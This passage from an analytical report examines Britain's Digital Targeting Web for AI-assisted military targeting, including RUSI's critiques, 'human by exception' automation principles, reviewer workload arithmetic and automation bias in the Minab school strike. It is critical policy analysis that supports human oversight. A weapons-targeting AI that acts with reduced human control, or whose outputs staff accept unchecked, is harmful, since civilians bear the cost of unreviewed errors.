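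That would be useful, though mainly for targets that planners have known about for some time. RUSI observed in 2025 that the work seemed to concentrate on deliberate targeting, which is slower. That is a reasonable place to start because mistakes are easier to catch when there is more time. But the public case for the web is based on fleeting targets, and better record-keeping for planned strikes will do little to help with those.

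Pollard (2026) was asked in April 2026 which month the product would arrive, and the written answer, *Navy*, said only that it would be in 2026. At the end of June, the Plan scheduled the first version of the Secret Cloud for "later in 2026". RUSI's November paper described the 2026 product as a commitment and reported significant progress on the concept and the technical integration. If the ministry has since met the deadline, it has not widely publicised the fact.

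### RUSI's criticisms and the ministry's replies

In October 2025 RUSI criticised the lack of measurable objectives. Officials had told companies that they wanted to increase the scale, pace and precision of targeting by 2030, but even for the first deadline, in 2027, it was unclear what would count as delivering a web. The ministry did not reply to RUSI directly. The closest it came was Pollard's statement in January 2026 that there would be no target date for full implementation, because Britain must keep adapting how it targets.

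This explains why the web has no completion date, but not why it lacks performance measures. A hospital never finishes treating patients, but it can still report how long they wait. RUSI had made much the same point when it warned against treating flexibility as incompatible with numbers. The Challenge Book partly addresses this by asking for work that delivers "measurable speed, scale, and precision", but it doesn't set any figures to meet.

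RUSI also criticised the procurement arrangements. The web's team would have no dedicated money until 2027, the year the web was due, so companies would have to work through existing contracts or give their time in the hope of payment later. This favoured the large, established suppliers, because small firms often can't afford to wait, even though the plan was supposed to avoid depending on any one supplier. RUSI feared too that companies helping to write the technical standards might write them to suit their own products.

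The Investment Plan partly addressed this with a four-year budget, but it did not show small companies what the ministry would buy or when. In November 2026 RUSI was still asking for clearer signals about funding and demand. RUSI also wanted regular ways for suppliers, users and the web's team to deal with each other, so that they relied less on informal relationships. Informal arrangements can work well while the same few people stay in post, but military officers usually change jobs every two or three years.

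RUSI's advice on technical design became more specific. In 2025, RUSI found that the team was deliberately avoiding reliance on a central design in order to move faster, and doubted whether the ministry could integrate complex systems from the bottom up. A year later, it urged the ministry to publish the web's standards and its reference architecture, the common plan that shows how the parts fit together. The ministry's July assurance about common standards is of limited use to companies until they can read those standards.

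The 2026 paper lists trust as a condition for success, and trust depends partly on checking software before troops rely on it. If security staff take nine months to approve an update, it may be out of date when it arrives, but if they approve it without proper checks, one bad update could give every connected headquarters the same false position. RUSI recommended methods that allow frequent, secure releases. These methods need skilled people, and RUSI listed shortages of digital skills among the problems to fix. A year after the Review, General Sir Richard Barrons told Forces News that the Integrated Force also needed competent people, as well as more money.

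The 2026 paper was the more favourable of the two, finding that the web had strong foundations but gaps in implementation. It called for exercises at realistic scale to test what the web achieves on the battlefield as well as whether the data moves. The obvious occasion is Steadfast Defender 2027, NATO's largest exercise, which RUSI had already said in 2025 would determine the web's success. Walker also planned to use it to test his mix of crewed vehicles, drones and one-way weapons. If both tests go ahead together, the ministry will have to work out, as in Estonia, how much of any improvement came from the network and how much from the new weapons.

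## Does faster targeting leave room for human judgement?

Hockenhull set a standard for lethal decisions that faster targeting could make harder to meet. In the Forces News interview *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*, he said that anyone making a decision that could kill people needs "surety" that they are making it "accurately and properly". He added that if AI is to play a part in such decisions, the forces have to understand how it works and what it is doing. The interview is undated, but he gave it while head of Strategic Command, so between May 2022 and August 2025.

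He credited AI with helping analysts identify targets with "pace and accuracy" and freeing them for more demanding work. His standard is workable if it doesn't require a commander to follow every calculation inside an image-recognition model, which even the model's designers can't do. In the example of the coastal battery, the commander could know what evidence the software had matched and that it sometimes mistakes lorries for launchers, which would be enough to know when to distrust it.

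Hockenhull did not say that a person must approve each strike. He didn't say so in his DSEI speech of September 2025 either, and the reviewers set no such rule in their description of the web. One of them, General Barrons, told MPs in July 2026 that AI would manage the web's data, "supervised by clever people", and that the web would support decisions by ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes his evidence. Supervision is a looser check than approval of each strike, because a supervisor can stop one recommendation out of fifty without having to approve the other forty-nine.

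### What British policy requires

Since 2022, the ministry has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. POST describes the policy as "meaningful human control", which includes human responsibility and accountability. Tollast and colleagues treat context-appropriate involvement as Britain's way of putting meaningful human control into practice. According to POST, Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human involvement.

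"Context-appropriate" can mean different things. For the coastal battery, it could mean that a commander looks at the picture and approves the strike. For a missile seconds away from a warship, it could mean that the captain switched the defences to automatic an hour earlier. Both are reasonable, but the rule doesn't specify which approach should apply to a drone hunting vehicles near a town. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a little harsh, because the wording does require some human involvement, but an engineer could not tell from it which steps need a person.

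The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that applies across the ministry, requires AI to comply with national and international law and to follow five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Hockenhull's demand that the forces understand their AI is close to the principle of understanding. Each major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. These officers can insist on proper testing before a system enters service, but they won't be present when tired staff have to judge dozens of recommendations in a single night.

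The policy may also loosen. At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that humans should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but that the forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". That would make human involvement a default that the forces could override. In August, Tollast and colleagues still described the 2022 wording as British policy.

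### More targets for the same deciders

If the web finds targets faster, it will send more cases to the people who have to judge them. A headquarters that receives ten times as many reports of possible launchers can employ more people to judge them, spend less time on each case, or delegate some of the decisions to junior commanders or to software. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, says that armed forces rely more on AI because analysts cannot process data at the speed the forces demand.

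The table illustrates the scale with simple arithmetic, based on 2,000 strikes a day, the peak that Ukraine's government claims for Delta. It does not describe how Ukraine reviews its targets.

| Review time for each strike | Total review time a day | Reviewers on duty at all hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 333 hours | 14 |
| 5 minutes | 167 hours | 7 |
| 1 minute | 33 hours | 2 |

A country at war could surely find enough people to keep fourteen reviewers on duty around the clock, which would take 42 people in three eight-hour shifts, plus some spare for leave and sickness. But the table spreads cases evenly through the day. If half of them came during a four-hour battle, the headquarters would need 42 reviewers on duty at once. The table also leaves out the targets that reviewers reject. If they rejected two for every one they approved, all the figures would triple. The reviewers would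 also need the authority to approve a strike and a lawyer to consult, both of which are harder to supply than extra desks.

Delay is a bigger problem than staffing. More reviewers can handle more cases at once, but each review still takes just as long. A ten-minute review wouldn't fit into the four-minute engagements that General Walker reported for Britain's corps headquarters, so the headquarters would have to shorten the review or do part of it beforehand.

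Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American estimate that small army teams could make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour with an AI targeting system. At that rate, each person in a team of twenty would have 72 seconds per decision. Many tactical decisions concern smaller matters than a strike, such as where to send a drone, so the estimate doesn't show how long anyone would spend approving an attack. Still, it explains why the article quotes legal scholars who fear that such speed "leaves little room for human judgement".

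Tollast and colleagues argue that in a large war, mid-level and even junior commanders will have to authorise most strikes. Ministers and senior officials became used to close involvement during counter-terrorism campaigns, when staff could plan an operation for weeks, but they will have to accept more risk or set more precise limits in advance. An official told the researchers that damage assessment is now "instantaneous on social media". Ministers therefore have to answer for a strike almost at once, which gives them a reason to keep the decisions themselves.

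A captain who makes the decision still exercises human judgement, but sees less of the war. Tollast and colleagues give the example of mobile phone masts, which enemy drones may use but friendly troops and civilians may also depend on. A junior officer under attack from those drones has a strong reason to destroy the mast, and may not know who else needs it.

The web's planners want software to match both sensors and weapons to targets automatically. Tollast and colleagues describe how a drone could then investigate something a satellite had detected and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no person involved. They doubt forces could use this method everywhere. An enemy can set up false radio and radar emissions, and a real headquarters may be in a built-up area, so people will often have to check in several stages before deciding.

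### "Human by exception"

In March 2026 the ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise showed slides to suppliers at an industry day for the web. Tollast and colleagues quote one of the strategic principles on the slides as "automation by default, human by exception". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which published supplier slides on 13 November, gave the phrase as "autonomous by default". The difference matters a little, because automation can mean only that a computer fills in a form, while autonomy suggests that the machine makes choices.

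There is no public definition of an exception. On a narrow reading, software would move, match and file the data, people would step in when that failed, and a commander would still approve every strike. On a broad reading, software would handle a target from detection to attack unless it flagged a problem. The ministry's policy and POST's description of the web as decision support both favour the narrow reading. But Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners often had no shared understanding of how their jobs would change, and that it was still unclear how the work would be organised, so suppliers may also be unsure which reading to design for.

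A weakness of the broad reading is that it relies on the software to flag doubtful cases for a person to check. If the software mistakes a bus for a launcher but assigns high confidence to the result, nobody will check it.

There is no known evidence that Hockenhull wrote or approved this wording, and he handed over his command in the same month as the industry day. The wording is also hard to reconcile with his interview, because a commander who sees only the exceptions will struggle to have "surety" about the rest.

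A second principle on the slides was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that this is a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for. Legal reviews and technical checks add steps, so they cannot speed up targeting.

They are right about checks that staff make while a target waits, but checks made beforehand are different. If lawyers have already agreed that forces may strike a certain type of launcher on open ground, well away from any building, the operator doesn't need to consult a lawyer before each strike. The ministry's own ethics advisers made a similar point in December 2025, when they described ethics as an enabler whose clear boundaries allow confident decisions and faster progress. The word "must" makes the principle too strong, because a legal check that finds a strike would be unlawful has to constrain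 the tempo by stopping that strike.

The slides also included a goal that Tollast and colleagues quote as "XX targets in XX time", so the actual numbers are unknown. They warn that such measures can make a force more lethal while displacing the human judgement it needs to win. A headquarters working to a quota gets credit only for the targets it approves, even when refusing one would be right.

Meanwhile, the ministry is buying AI software to support targeting decisions. According to Drone Wars UK, it invited companies in July 2025 to develop such software for the British Army, with a focus on what the tender called the "Decide" element, and 26 companies later won contracts.

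### When people trust the software too much

Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the machine. People tend to accept a computer's advice even when they have reason to question it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the panel that a false output from a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Designers should therefore make sure that users can challenge, correct or ignore the software's output.

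Small design details could decide whether officers use their own judgement. If an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, most officers in a hurry will accept. The panel also noted that AI used long before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. For instance, software that chooses where to send the drones also determines which vehicles the commander will see.

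The most serious recent warning comes from an American strike planned with an American system. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country, killing at least 157 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval medical facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of the site, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years.

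The Pentagon had still not published its investigation more than six months later. Most of what is known about the causes comes from officials involved in the investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News, whose findings Drone Wars UK relayed. They said staff had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff expected the Maven Smart System, the American targeting software, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and some relied too heavily on its AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target.

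None of this shows that the software selected the school, or that a slower review would have saved it. If the target file still showed the building as part of the base, people had already had years of peacetime to correct the mistake. Tollast and colleagues also caution that the civilian toll in Iran is hard to separate from the Pentagon's decision to cut its civilian protection offices. But the officials' account does describe a plausible way for a check to be missed. Some staff assumed that the software was checking for old information, so they had less reason to check for it themselves.

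This matters for the web's first version, which appears to concentrate on planned targets. Such targets allow extra time for checking, but in the Iran campaign staff lost much of that time when the war began and they had to review the whole list at once. A live record of each target would help if it showed when someone last confirmed what the building was, and if the rules specified who was responsible for checking.

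### Is the extra speed worth it?

Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes oversight and accountability and "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". His organisation calculates that if a force strikes 1,000 targets a day, a failure rate of even 1% could mean ten incidents involving civilians every day. The 1% is an assumption, but whatever the true rate, a force that carries out ten times as many strikes has to cut it by 90% to make the same number of mistakes. Cole's "inevitably" is too strong, since better information might achieve that, but nobody has published evidence that the British web would.

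The best argument for speed is that delay also kills people. Automatic air defences can respond to a missile faster than a human operator can, and armed forces have used them for more than 20 years, as POST noted in an earlier briefing on military automation. Britain has one, a gun system called Phalanx. Few people would want a sailor to review each incoming missile at length. But an object flying at a warship at high speed is much easier to identify as a target than a lorry near a village. So although Phalanx is a good precedent for automating a ship's last defence, it is a poor one for automating the hunt for launchers.

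Some practitioners interviewed by Tollast and colleagues went further and doubted the need for such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, because Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them and slowing down would put British forces at risk. That risk is real and is a good reason to make checks quicker, but it cannot justify leaving them out, because the law protects civilians whatever the enemy does.

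Better data could also improve targeting decisions. Tollast and colleagues accept that, in theory, software with more information about each target could identify it with more certainty, help staff choose a suitable weapon and estimate the harm to civilians more accurately. They add that this remains hard to achieve, partly because digital systems bring new vulnerabilities that need their own safeguards.

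Faster targeting doesn't have to reduce the time for judgement. Suppose a headquarters takes an hour to deal with a target and spends 45 minutes of it retyping coordinates and waiting for replies. If the Digital Targeting Web removed those 45 minutes and the commander spent five of them on a more careful look, the process would take 20 minutes and still include more judgement than before. Whether this happens depends on how the headquarters uses the time it saves. If it had a quota of targets to meet, it would use that time for the next strike.

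*Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, a paper from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for the study of air power, proposes settling the difficult questions in advance. It argues that, with the right policy in place, forces could automate much of their tactical targeting and keep strategic targeting under central control. Commanders, lawyers and politicians would have to become comfortable with limited, "and sometimes no, direct human involvement" in the use of lethal force.

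Setting rules in advance would work best for narrow classes of target in empty places. Whoever writes a rule for launchers in general can't know that a family will have just taken shelter beside one of them. A person or sensor still has to confirm, at the moment of the strike, that the conditions the rule was based on hold.

### Outside scrutiny

The Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. According to the ministry, the panel was meant to meet several times a year and had no power to make decisions. Its members included academics, people from industry and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on the harm weapons cause. The panel met in February 2025 and not again until 3 December. Between the two meetings, the government published the Strategic Defence Review and began work on the Digital Targeting Web. At the December meeting, members asked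 to meet more often, according to the minutes.

The panel also warned that if engineers build legal and ethical checks around what the machines require, human oversight may gradually become secondary to the technology, even with a person present at every step. It suggested that future doctrine could look at how forces keep track of each AI system that contributed to a decision and who checked it.

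That is the panel's last known meeting. Drone Wars UK reports that the ministry has since replaced the panel with its AI Expert Advisory Group, so the ethics advisers probably never discussed the slides that suppliers saw three months later. Drone Wars UK also points to Taskforce RAID, a new £100 million effort to speed up the armed forces' adoption of AI, which ministers have exempted from some standard financial and procedural controls.

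When the ministry announced the web in 2025, campaigners warned in the Morning Star's *MoD's £1bn AI spend could make violence 'more opaque, less accountable'* (2025) that violence could also become "increasingly automated". In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, a charity that records the harm from explosive weapons, made the objection more specific by criticising secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards.

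In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) also criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm, a problem it could address whatever it decides about automation. Tollast and colleagues note that the ministry has itself identified vulnerabilities in its policies for reducing and responding to such harm. Without reliable records of whom its strikes kill, the ministry could measure how much the web had sped up targeting but not whether targeting decisions had become better or worse.
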